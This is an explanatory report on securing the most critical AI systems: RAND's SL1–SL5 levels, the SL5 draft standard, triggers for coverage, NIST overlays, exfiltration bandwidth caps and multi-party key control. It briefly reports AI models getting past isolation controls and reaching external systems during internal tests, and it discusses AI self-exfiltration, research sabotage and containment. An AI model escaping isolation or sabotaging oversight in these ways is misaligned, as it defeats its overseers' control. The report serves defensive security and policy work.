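# Multi-party verification, physical security, red-teaming and formal proofs for the most critical AI systems

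## High-assurance AI deployments and what they must withstand

A high-assurance AI deployment is an AI system in use, inside or outside the company that built it, whose safety and security claims must hold against capable and deliberate opponents. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated property holds. For most software, the customer trusts the vendor, and the vendor follows ordinary commercial practice. That may not be enough for a small number of very capable AI systems, so researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed four stricter requirements: checks shared among several parties, physical protection of the site and hardware, regular red-team exercises (authorised attempts to defeat the defences), and formal proofs (machine-checked demonstrations that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property) that stay valid as the system changes.

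Suppose a developer has trained a model that can automate AI research and uses it only internally. Copies of the model write code, run experiments and help design their successor. The developer tells its government, and perhaps a rival that has agreed to the same limits, that nobody has stolen the model, that the version now running is the one that passed its safety tests, and that the company uses it only as declared. The outsiders must decide whether to rely on these claims. They can't try the model themselves, as they could with a public chatbot, so all they have to go on is a building and the developer's written statement.

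Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat a company in roughly this position as a primary use case for the strictest protection. They expect that as AI takes over research, a model's value will come more from work inside the company than from selling access to it. They also expect rival states to have strong reasons to steal or sabotage such a model.

A thief would most want the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the policy research organisation RAND (2024). Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

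### Four sources of failure

The developer's claims can turn out false in four ways. An outside attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, can copy the weights or tamper with them. An insider with a legitimate badge can do the same. The operator (the organisation that runs the system and its site) can deceive its verifiers by showing them one model and running another. The AI system can act against its operator by copying itself elsewhere or secretly sabotaging the research it does. OpenAI reported in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its own models got past isolation controls during internal tests.

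The four requirements bear on these failures unevenly.

| Source of failure | Shared checks | Physical protection | Red-team exercises | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | One stolen identity does not suffice | Keeps the attacker away from the hardware | Find ways in | Exclude some software flaws |
| Insider | A second person must agree | Nobody is alone with the hardware | Test what staff could take | Limit what any user's request can do |
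| Deceptive operator | Outsiders compare claims with records | Little help: the operator runs the site | Help only if outsiders control them | Outsiders can recheck the proof, but not whether it fits the running system |
| AI system itself | People must approve critical actions | Removes routes to the outside | Test whether the model can get out | Can cover the enclosure, not the model's aims |

The row for the deceptive operator has the least in it because guards, cameras and locked cages protect well against burglars, but the company whose honesty is in question controls them. The rows also overlap in practice. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired, so an insider may be acting for an outside attacker with a very large budget.

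### RAND's five security levels

RAND graded security from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5) by the attacker that a system can withstand. Each level corresponds to a class of attack operation with a rough size and budget. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the same five classes when they extended the scheme from model weights to research ideas.

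| Level | Attacker to stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
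| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit poorly into this table because a disgruntled senior researcher has access but nothing like a million dollars or ten accomplices. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ.

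Each level includes the controls of the levels below it, and the number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND defined an SL4 system as one that can "likely" thwart most operations of its class, but an SL5 system only as one that someone could plausibly claim thwarts most of them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about these upper levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore better understood as an engineering target than as a measured property of any building.

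RAND's 2024 scale also covers only theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not tampering with the model. It assumes the defender wants to keep the weights safe, and a developer could reach SL5 while lying about what it does with its model.

### The adversary in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 with members from AI companies, data-centre firms and government, wrote the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published. Their benchmark adversary, described in almost the same words as RAND's top class of attacker, is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

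That figure understates the attacker's resources because it covers only spending on the one operation, not the state's existing infrastructure or the access it has built up over decades. RAND made a related point: an analyst might estimate that a working attack on a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop and conclude that few would bother, but a state that already has one can use it again at little extra cost. The defender therefore has to assume that some layers of defense will fail. The attacker also won't keep to computer networks. The draft also lists insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion, signals that leak from equipment, and inputs crafted to subvert the AI.

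The draft protects more than RAND's original scheme did. It adds integrity (nobody has altered the model) and availability (the model keeps working) to secrecy, and it covers research methods, the data that goes into a model and the model's output as well as weights. Research methods may be the hardest of these to keep secret. Weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers, but someone can pass on an idea for better training in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to obtain such ideas, and the experts at their workshop worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal things by accident. An AI system that does research routinely produces such ideas, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

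Version 0.1 of the draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the danger, class such a model as a distinct form of insider, and argue that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against it. The argument is fairly good for escape, since a network with no outside connection keeps a model in as well as keeping spies out. It is weaker for sabotage, because the model has legitimate access to the research and does much of it, and the draft's main tools for judging human insiders, such as background checks and interviews with referees, have no obvious counterpart for software. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) said she thought no specification could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment would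 give people time to find something better.

### Protecting a system and proving that it is protected

Protection is a fact about the system: the weights are safe or they are not. Proof is a matter of what other people have good reason to believe. The two come apart easily. A developer may have excellent security that no outsider can confirm, and another may pass an inspection on a well-chosen day. The SL5 draft deals almost wholly with protection. It borrows American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but it makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the authority that accredits the site. For the rival government in the opening case, that accreditation is one more statement by the developer. (AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale from January 2026, address the other matter: how much confidence an audit of an AI company gives.)

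Proving to outsiders that a system is well protected can also weaken its protection. An outsider who wants to check the defences asks for floor plans, software, logs and staff lists, all of which a spy would want too. Each inspector is another person with access, and any measuring device or data link installed for them is another possible way in. Under the draft, anyone without the highest staff clearance needs a continuous escort inside the protected area, where a foreign inspector would be very unwelcome.

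RAND wrote in 2024 that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share, but that when the public interest is at stake, policymakers need a common understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security. Governments must also decide how much to disclose about their own tests. The White House talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models but did not plan to publish the details, and safety advocates objected. The columnist in Semafor's *View* agreed with them that nobody accepts secret tests for medicines or cars, but thought some of the secrecy was reasonable because knowledge of a model's offensive abilities has strategic value.

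Some secrecy is compatible with proof, though, if the checker can confirm one fact without seeing everything behind it. Cryptography offers tools for this.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that anyone can compute with a fixed public recipe. Under the widely used recipe SHA-256, the hash of "hello" is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights on the day of a safety test, and an inspector can later check that the server holds the same file by hashing it there and comparing the two hashes, without taking a copy away.

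A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret number, the private key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. In a toy version, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33 and keep the remainder. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, gets 16,384, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 16. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, gets 4,096, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had changed the message so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and use those factors to work out the private key.

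An encryption key is a secret that locks and unlocks data. Suppose the data is 472 and the key is 915. Adding them digit by digit and dropping any carried ten gives 387, which is useless to a thief without the key. Subtracting the key the same way restores 472. Encrypted weights on a stolen disk are also useless without the key. But the key is then as valuable as the weights and far easier to smuggle, since a modern one fits on a slip of paper. The processor must also unlock the weights to use them. The SL5 draft therefore calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on keys as well as on weights, and for AI chips that unlock data only inside the chip.

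Hashes and signatures don't ensure that an operator is honest. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but the operator's machines may be running a different one. A valid signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but a deceitful operator can sign a false statement.

### What exists in 2026

The cryptographic tools, two-person rules and government standards for secure rooms are established. No known law requires an AI developer to combine multi-party verification, physical security, red-teaming and formal proofs, but there are drafts and proposals. A web page by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, still lists the SL5 draft as version 0.1, with an update dated 4 June 2026. The American standards institute NIST has published an initial public draft of a document on securing AI data centres, according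 to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Technology for checking agreements between parties that distrust one another is less mature, and Fist, Khan and colleagues list it in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* among the things the United States should hurry to develop.

RAND has proposed ways to reach two of its security levels, SL3 and SL5. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to twelve months. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders could construct SL5 sites today from proven technologies. These sites would run finished models with fixed software and few outside connections, which might suit an emergency service but not a developer whose model writes and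 runs new experiments every day. RAND also still recommends detailed design work and prototypes.

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. That estimate is old for this field, and she had no public figures to base it on. The SL5 Task Force states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat the companies' security as a national responsibility and stop leaving it to them as a business decision.

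Time may be the tightest constraint. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and secure buildings and chips take years to design. The draft also cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, the developer in the opening case could be running its model before there is a site fit to protect it. The task force considers this likely on the present path.

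## Deciding which systems are covered and writing the requirements

Before anyone builds such a site, whoever writes the rules has to decide that the developer's model needs it. They do this by choosing a trigger, the fact that brings a system under the rules. They then choose the assets to protect, the adversary to defend against, and the controls (individual security measures) to require. Finally, they give each control a measurable value, make someone responsible for it, and set a date for reviewing the result. The texts published so far handle the first four steps much better than these last three.

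### Four triggers and what each one misses

Thiergart and colleagues use a capability trigger in the SL5 draft. A model is covered, meaning it needs the strictest protection, if it passes certain capability thresholds that its developer sets. OpenAI uses the same kind of trigger in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and has applied it to its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, after running tests over the previous few days, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems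 without a person guiding each step. The designation calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible form for a trigger, since it puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. But the trigger still came late. Less than four weeks passed between the warning and the designation. The SL5 Task Force hopes companies will be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, assuming the buildings and chips already exist. (OpenAI's Critical level doesn't require SL5, but an SL5 trigger based on similar tests would have the same problem.) The tests can also be dangerous, so some of the protection they are meant to trigger has to be in place before they are run. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as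 Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

A trigger can instead depend on use. NIST divides its planned AI guidance this way in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, with separate documents for assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. A rule that covered automated AI research would apply to the developer in the opening case from the day it started using its model for that work. But a thief may use stolen weights for something other than their declared use, so weights that could run a research programme need the same protection even if the company uses them only to summarise documents.

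The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the American defence act for fiscal 2026, applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Department of Defense. Basing coverage on contracts helps with enforcement, because the department can refuse to buy. However, the developer in the opening case sells nothing to the department, so it would not be covered. A company could also sell the department an older model and keep a newer one. The section would then cover the source code and methods behind the older model, but the newer model's weights appear to fall outside it.

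The last option is to decide coverage by the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match new legal requirements, uses the definitions in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act to decide what it covers. California's definition starts at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A developer knows this figure before training begins, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. But it is a crude measure of danger, and a small model trained on the output of a large one can fall below the threshold.

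| Trigger | Example | When the developer knows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | SL5 draft, OpenAI's Critical level | After testing a model, perhaps a half-trained one | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out, and research ideas not yet built into a model |
| Use | NIST's planned overlays | When it decides what to do with the model | What a thief could do with the same weights |
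| Contract | Section 1513 | On signing | Models that stay inside the company |
| Training computation | California and EU definitions | Before training starts | Small models with dangerous abilities |

These approaches have different gaps, so a combination would probably work better than any one alone. Planned computation or a capability forecast could trigger the preparations, and tests would then show whether the full controls are needed. A contract or statute would give someone outside the company the power to require them.

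### Assets and adversary

These texts list similar but not identical assets. Congress included the software that checks whether a model is trustworthy, along with weights, source code, methods and data. That is a good addition, because an attacker who alters this software can get a tampered model through its safety tests without changing the tests' published rules. Thiergart and colleagues add inputs and outputs, since an attacker can poison the inputs and train an imitation model on the outputs.

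The cost depends largely on the choice of adversary. The SL5 draft applies only part of the American rules for secure rooms, and which part depends on the threat. A company worried about theft of weights and keys needs one subset, while a company that also fears sabotage, theft of research ideas or a model acting on its own needs another. Congress instead told the Secretary of Defense to make the strictest requirements similar to those for national security systems, the government's own most sensitive computers, and to prioritise the most capable AI systems, those likely to interest attackers most.

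Any such choice goes out of date. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If a criminal group can rent a model that does the work of a hundred specialists, the group no longer belongs in the class where RAND put it in 2024, and a company that built its defences against that class will have less protection than it thinks.

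### How a control overlay works

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and organisations that need high security commonly use it. Each control has a standard text, often with gaps for the organisation to fill. Control PE-3(8), for instance, requires entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at "organization-defined locations", to stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by filling gaps and adding guidance, while the original wording stays in force. In PE-3(8), Thiergart and colleagues filled the gap with all entrances and exits of the rooms where covered models may be.

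They chose this format because the catalogue has long been used, companies that already follow it can adopt the additions easily, and readers can see at once what SL5 requires beyond existing practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding to it until a standard written for AI data centres exists. The foundation found that existing data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against signals leaking from equipment, except at classified sites. It also found that monitoring methods that work in an ordinary office network may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster.

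The SL5 draft covers 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's 20 families. Thiergart and colleagues picked controls with long lead times, so 14 of the 43 concern buying equipment and checking suppliers, and another 11 concern networks and communications. None comes from the families for audit records, security assessment or incident response. A company that met only these 43 controls would be a long way from SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete overlay on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's set of requirements for cloud systems that hold information classified as secret.

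The draft is also unevenly detailed. It sets background checks to be repeated every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive, and it gives the exact attenuation that shielded equipment racks must achieve. But for ten of the 43 controls, the added guidance does little more than refer the reader to NIST's separate publication on supply chains.

The protection an overlay gives also depends on the baseline it is added to. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the catalogue's moderate baseline in place, which is meant for systems whose failure would do serious but not severe harm. Two companies could truthfully say they follow an AI overlay of SP 800-53, even though one might stop a patient foreign intelligence service and the other would struggle to stop a competent criminal. A buyer or regulator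 who hears this claim should first ask which baseline the company uses.

### Turning "prevent theft of weights" into a testable requirement

The catalogue's control against data theft, SC-7(10), requires an organisation to prevent the removal of information and to test this at a frequency it chooses. An auditor can do very little with the first requirement, because a company appears to meet it if it has lost nothing so far or hasn't noticed a loss.

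Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems can read covered model weights. Even an undetected thief would need a very long time to steal the weights. But they give no figure for the cap, list it among their open questions, and don't specify the frequency of the tests.

The company can calculate the missing figure from its assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill 2 terabytes and that a thief could compress them to a quarter of that and still have a useful model. The thief must then get out 0.5 terabytes, or 4 trillion bits. If the company wants this to take at least a year (about 31.5 million seconds), the cap is 4 trillion divided by 31.5 million, or about 127,000 bits per second. The company might round this down to 120,000.

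At about 32 bits per token of text, that cap allows only 3,750 tokens per second, the output of fewer than 40 copies of a model that each write 100 tokens per second. A company with automated research might want to run thousands of copies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within the cap, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies, combining results before they leave the enclave, and moving data-heavy systems into it. They also acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary.

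The draft allows several enclaves at different facilities, and they may hold the same model. A thief who can take a different quarter of the weights from each of four enclaves needs three months instead of a year. The cap should therefore apply to the enclaves' combined total.

| Part of the requirement | SL5 draft | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A hardware cap with no figure | 120,000 bits per second for all enclaves that hold the model, taken together |
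| Test | "Exfiltration tests", with no method | Testers inside the enclaves send random data out through every connection for 24 hours, and the cap holds if no more than 1.3 gigabytes arrive |
| Frequency | The organisation decides | Before first use, every three months, and after any change to the boundary |
| Owner | Nobody in particular | The head of network security, who may not run the test |
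| Review | No date | Every six months, and whenever a smaller model becomes a covered model |

An inspector can check every line of the right-hand column, but the requirement is much narrower than the original demand. It does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and the capped rate still allows 324 million tokens of output to leave each day, which a rival could use to train an imitation. Each of these routes needs its own value and test, and a vague demand makes it hard to see how many routes there are.

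### The public rules and their legal force

NIST has two relevant projects. One is SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published as a draft in July 2026. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay. It divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and describes the threats to each. It counts AI agents among the possible insiders because they act on their own. Its recommendations include logging users' queries and the model's replies, requiring a person's final approval before a model goes into service, and designing the site from the start so that it can show its compliance continuously.

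The draft covers only the computing environment. A related project is to cover the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff. Guo and Tomlinson also assume a more open site than the SL5 draft does, one that serves many customers and exchanges data with the outside, and they mention a cap on data flows only as an option for some high-security sites. The recommendations include no numbers that an inspector could check, and they are voluntary for organisations outside government. Guo and Tomlinson took comments until 25 September 2026, and NIST describes the text as groundwork for later guidelines.

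NIST's second project is the set of AI overlays mentioned above. NIST had hoped to issue a public draft of the first overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026 it had posted a concept paper and an annotated outline on the project's page, but no draft overlay. That day NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name, as an executive order required. The overlays won't bind companies either. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

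The change of name could eventually affect coverage. The order puts no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), but it required a White House adviser to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" by late November 2026 and consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can make that change, but if it did, laws that rely on the old definition could cover more or fewer systems.

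Section 1513 is a binding law that directs the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework and then require contractors to follow it, through the department's purchasing rules or similar means. Contractors have no new duties under the section until that requirement is in place. Congress set a deadline for a progress report, 180 days after enactment, in mid-June 2026, but none for the framework or the purchasing rules. It did ask for an implementation plan with milestones, funding and measures of progress, so on paper the section deals with the later steps better than the technical drafts do.

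European law already covers developers that have no government contract. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to settle what counts as adequate. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then takes measures to meet that goal. The company therefore largely chooses which attackers to defend against, and that choice affects the cost more than any other step. California's act is even less strict on this point, since it requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but prescribes no level of security.

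The American executive branch has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A new federal task force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can still have legal consequences, because over time they shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

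| Text | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Version 0.1, by a non-profit group | Nobody |
| SP 800-239 | Draft, comments closed in September 2026 | No private company |
| NIST's AI overlays | Concept paper and outline in October 2026 | No private company |
| Section 1513 | Law since December 2025 | The Secretary of Defense now, contractors once the rules exist |
| EU AI Act and code | Law, with a voluntary code | Providers of models with systemic risk |
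| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody in law |

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI now has two frameworks with different coverage. The Frontier Governance Framework follows the legal definitions and covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's own decisions and includes practices that go beyond the law. If a developer kept its best model to itself, as in the opening case, most of the protection would therefore depend on the voluntary framework.

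Voluntary rules can have real effects. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed its work so that its monitoring, alignment and security could keep up with the risks. It cited early evidence about Astra and an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. eWeek reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but that it admitted its safety rulebook was out of date and was rewriting it. Companies should fix bad rules, but outsiders who rely on voluntary rules have to accept that a company can change them whenever it likes, for good reasons or bad ones.

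OpenAI itself has asked for firmer requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements based on capability, and would support state laws until Congress acted. That month the company also called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Requiring one before training would move the decision earlier than any capability test can. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, the case would have to rest on forecasts and on the quality of the containment.

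### Whether to impose requirements now

Much of the argument for starting now rests on how long it takes to change chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that deny the host computer access to their memory and run only authorised code. Designers have to include these features before the design goes to the factory, so a company that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation of chips. Sites and vetted staff also have long lead times. Nevo proposes a national sprint towards SL5 for similar reasons.

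The task force asks companies to prepare for SL5 but not yet to work under its conditions. This partly answers the objection about lost speed, because a company that has built a secure site but not yet activated the strictest rules can work much as before. It doesn't answer the objection about cost, because the company must pay for the buildings and chips even if it never moves to SL5. The draft includes no estimate of that cost.

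The rules could slow development considerably once they take effect. Programmers couldn't work interactively on systems inside a Weight Enclave, since all code would have to be tested and signed first. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires large transfers to go by encrypted disk. Milder safeguards already disrupt work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to weigh the slowdown in AI development against the security benefits.

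Critics could also say that it is too early for a standard. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres lack established standards and best practices, and the SL5 draft has a long list of open questions. An architect needs answers to several of them before construction starts. For example, Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much shielding its racks need. Some of the least certain requirements are therefore also among the most urgent. A company that builds now has to guess, and the safe guess costs more.

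A developer that adopts strict rules alone is at a disadvantage because it spends money and time that its competitors don't. National requirements would remove this disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones. This is a weaker objection to security measures than to other restraints on AI. Pausing research for safety lets a careless rival gain ground, whereas protecting model weights keeps them from that rival even if it doesn't protect its own. Security measures are worth adopting alone as long as the lead they preserve is longer than the delay they cause. That may be true of secure chips and well-chosen sites, but it is doubtful for a cap that lets fewer than 40 copies of a model communicate with the rest of the company.

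Given these arguments, the parts of this work should probably be settled at different times. Chip specifications and sites need to be settled now, and mistakes there would mainly waste money. A law could soon define the trigger for coverage and the adversary to defend against, since developers need to know both before they can plan. Exact values, such as the bandwidth cap, should be tried on a working prototype and then put in an annex that a regulator can revise every few months.

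## Requiring more than one person to approve a critical action

The bandwidth cap would not stop an employee who has permission to copy the weights onto a disk. Multi-party authorization addresses this risk by allowing a critical action only when a set number of separate people or keys approve it. When two approvals are required, it is usually called dual authorization. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation decide which actions need multi-party authorization, but emphasise operations that involve covered models or the keys that protect them. For the developer in the opening case, at least five actions need it.

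| Action | What one dishonest person could do with it |
|---|---|
| Exporting weights | Give a rival a complete copy of the model |
| Changing deployed weights | Replace the version that passed its safety tests |
| Releasing keys | Unlock every encrypted copy, including old backups |
| Disabling a safeguard | Switch off the monitoring, then do something else on this list |
| Altering logs | Remove the evidence afterwards |

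The NIST catalogue has optional controls that fit two of these. One, quoted in Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*, requires dual authorization for changes to system components that the organisation names. The other, described in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, covers moving or deleting audit records. The SL5 draft includes neither so far. The missing control on audit records is more worrying, because someone who can erase a log without a second person's approval can hide misuse of any other power.

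### One export request from filing to record

Suppose an engineer needs a copy of the 2-terabyte weights at a second site. Sending them at 120,000 bits per second, the cap in the earlier example, would take more than four years, so the copy has to be moved on an encrypted disk. The procedure below is illustrative and builds on features of Anthropic's system and the SL5 draft.

1. The engineer logs in with a physical security key and files a request with the hash of the weights file, the destination, the reason and a deadline.
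2. The approval software checks that the engineer may make such a request and forwards it to the people who may approve it. The engineer is never one of them.
3. The head of the project decides whether the work really needs a second copy. It would usually be safer to run the experiment where the weights already are.
4. A weight custodian, who holds the highest staff clearance, compares the hash with the company's register of models and checks that the destination is an approved enclave.
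5. Both approvers sign the same text with their own keys, so any later change to it means starting again.
6. A machine in the enclave checks both signatures, encrypts one copy so that only the receiving enclave can unlock it, and writes it to the disk. The permission runs out after four hours, whether or not anyone has used it.
7. The log keeps the request, both signatures, the disk's serial number and the time. Staff at the receiving site hash the file when it arrives and close the request. If it is still open the next day, an alarm goes off.

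Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security key, the written justification, the second person's approval at the time of the request, and the automatic expiry. The SL5 draft adds that at least one custodian must take part in any operation on weights. In Anthropic's system the requester is one of the two parties, so only one other person has to agree, whereas the procedure above requires two others. Two companies that both claim "two-party control" may therefore require different numbers of approvers, and an outsider should ask whether the requester counts as one of the parties.

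### Software approvals, split keys and threshold signatures

The simplest way to enforce the rule is with a program that blocks the action until it has recorded two approvals. This is cheap and flexible, but an administrator may be able to get around it by rewriting the policy, creating a second account and approving with both, or reading the storage directly.

Splitting a key enforces the rule mathematically. Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979. If any two of three custodians should be able to recover the key 915 from the earlier encryption example, the company picks a prime number larger than the key, say 1009, and a random number, say 200. It adds 200 to the key for custodian 1, 400 for custodian 2 and 600 for custodian 3, then subtracts 1009 from any sum that exceeds it. The shares are 106, 306 and 506.

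Custodians 1 and 2 can subtract 106 from 306 to get the random number, 200. Subtracting 200 from 106 gives −94, and adding 1009 gives the key, 915. Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is exactly one random number that would have produced a share of 106. Any two shares are enough because all three lie on a straight line, and two points determine a line. For a rule of three out of five, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

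A key split among several custodians is vulnerable when they recombine it, because the whole key is then on one machine. Whoever controls that machine can keep a copy and use it later without the custodians' approval. So can whoever controls the machine that first split the key.

Threshold signatures avoid this because the custodians can sign without reassembling the key. In the earlier toy signature, the private key was 7, the divisor 33 and the signature on the hash 4 was 16. One custodian could hold the share 3 and another the share 4, which add up to 7. The first raises 4 to the 3rd power and gets 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The second raises 4 to the 4th power and gets 256, which leaves 25. Anyone can then multiply 31 by 25 to get 775, which leaves 16. This is the signature the whole key would have made, yet neither custodian has seen the other's share. Real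 schemes combine this with Shamir's method to allow rules such as three out of five, and in some of them the custodians create their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists. Threshold decryption similarly lets custodians unlock data using their separate shares.

| Mechanism | What an administrator can't do alone | What an administrator may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in software | Very little, if the same person runs the approval software | Change the policy, invent an approver, read the storage directly |
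| Split key | Unlock the data before the custodians meet | Copy the key from the machine that reassembles it |
| Threshold signature | Forge an approval | Show the signers a false request, or alter the machine that checks signatures |

None of the three protects weights that are already unlocked in a processor's memory. Protecting a key also does not always prevent its misuse. The Dutch company DigiNotar issued certificates, which vouch that a website is genuine, and kept its signing keys in protected hardware. In 2011 an intruder took over the servers that controlled this hardware and used them to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google, without needing to extract a key.

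### How many custodians

A higher threshold makes theft harder, but it also raises the chance that too few custodians will be available when they need to act. Suppose each custodian is corrupt with probability 0.02 and available with probability 0.9, and that these events are all independent.

If two custodians must both agree, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The chance that both are available is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so almost one request in five has to wait.

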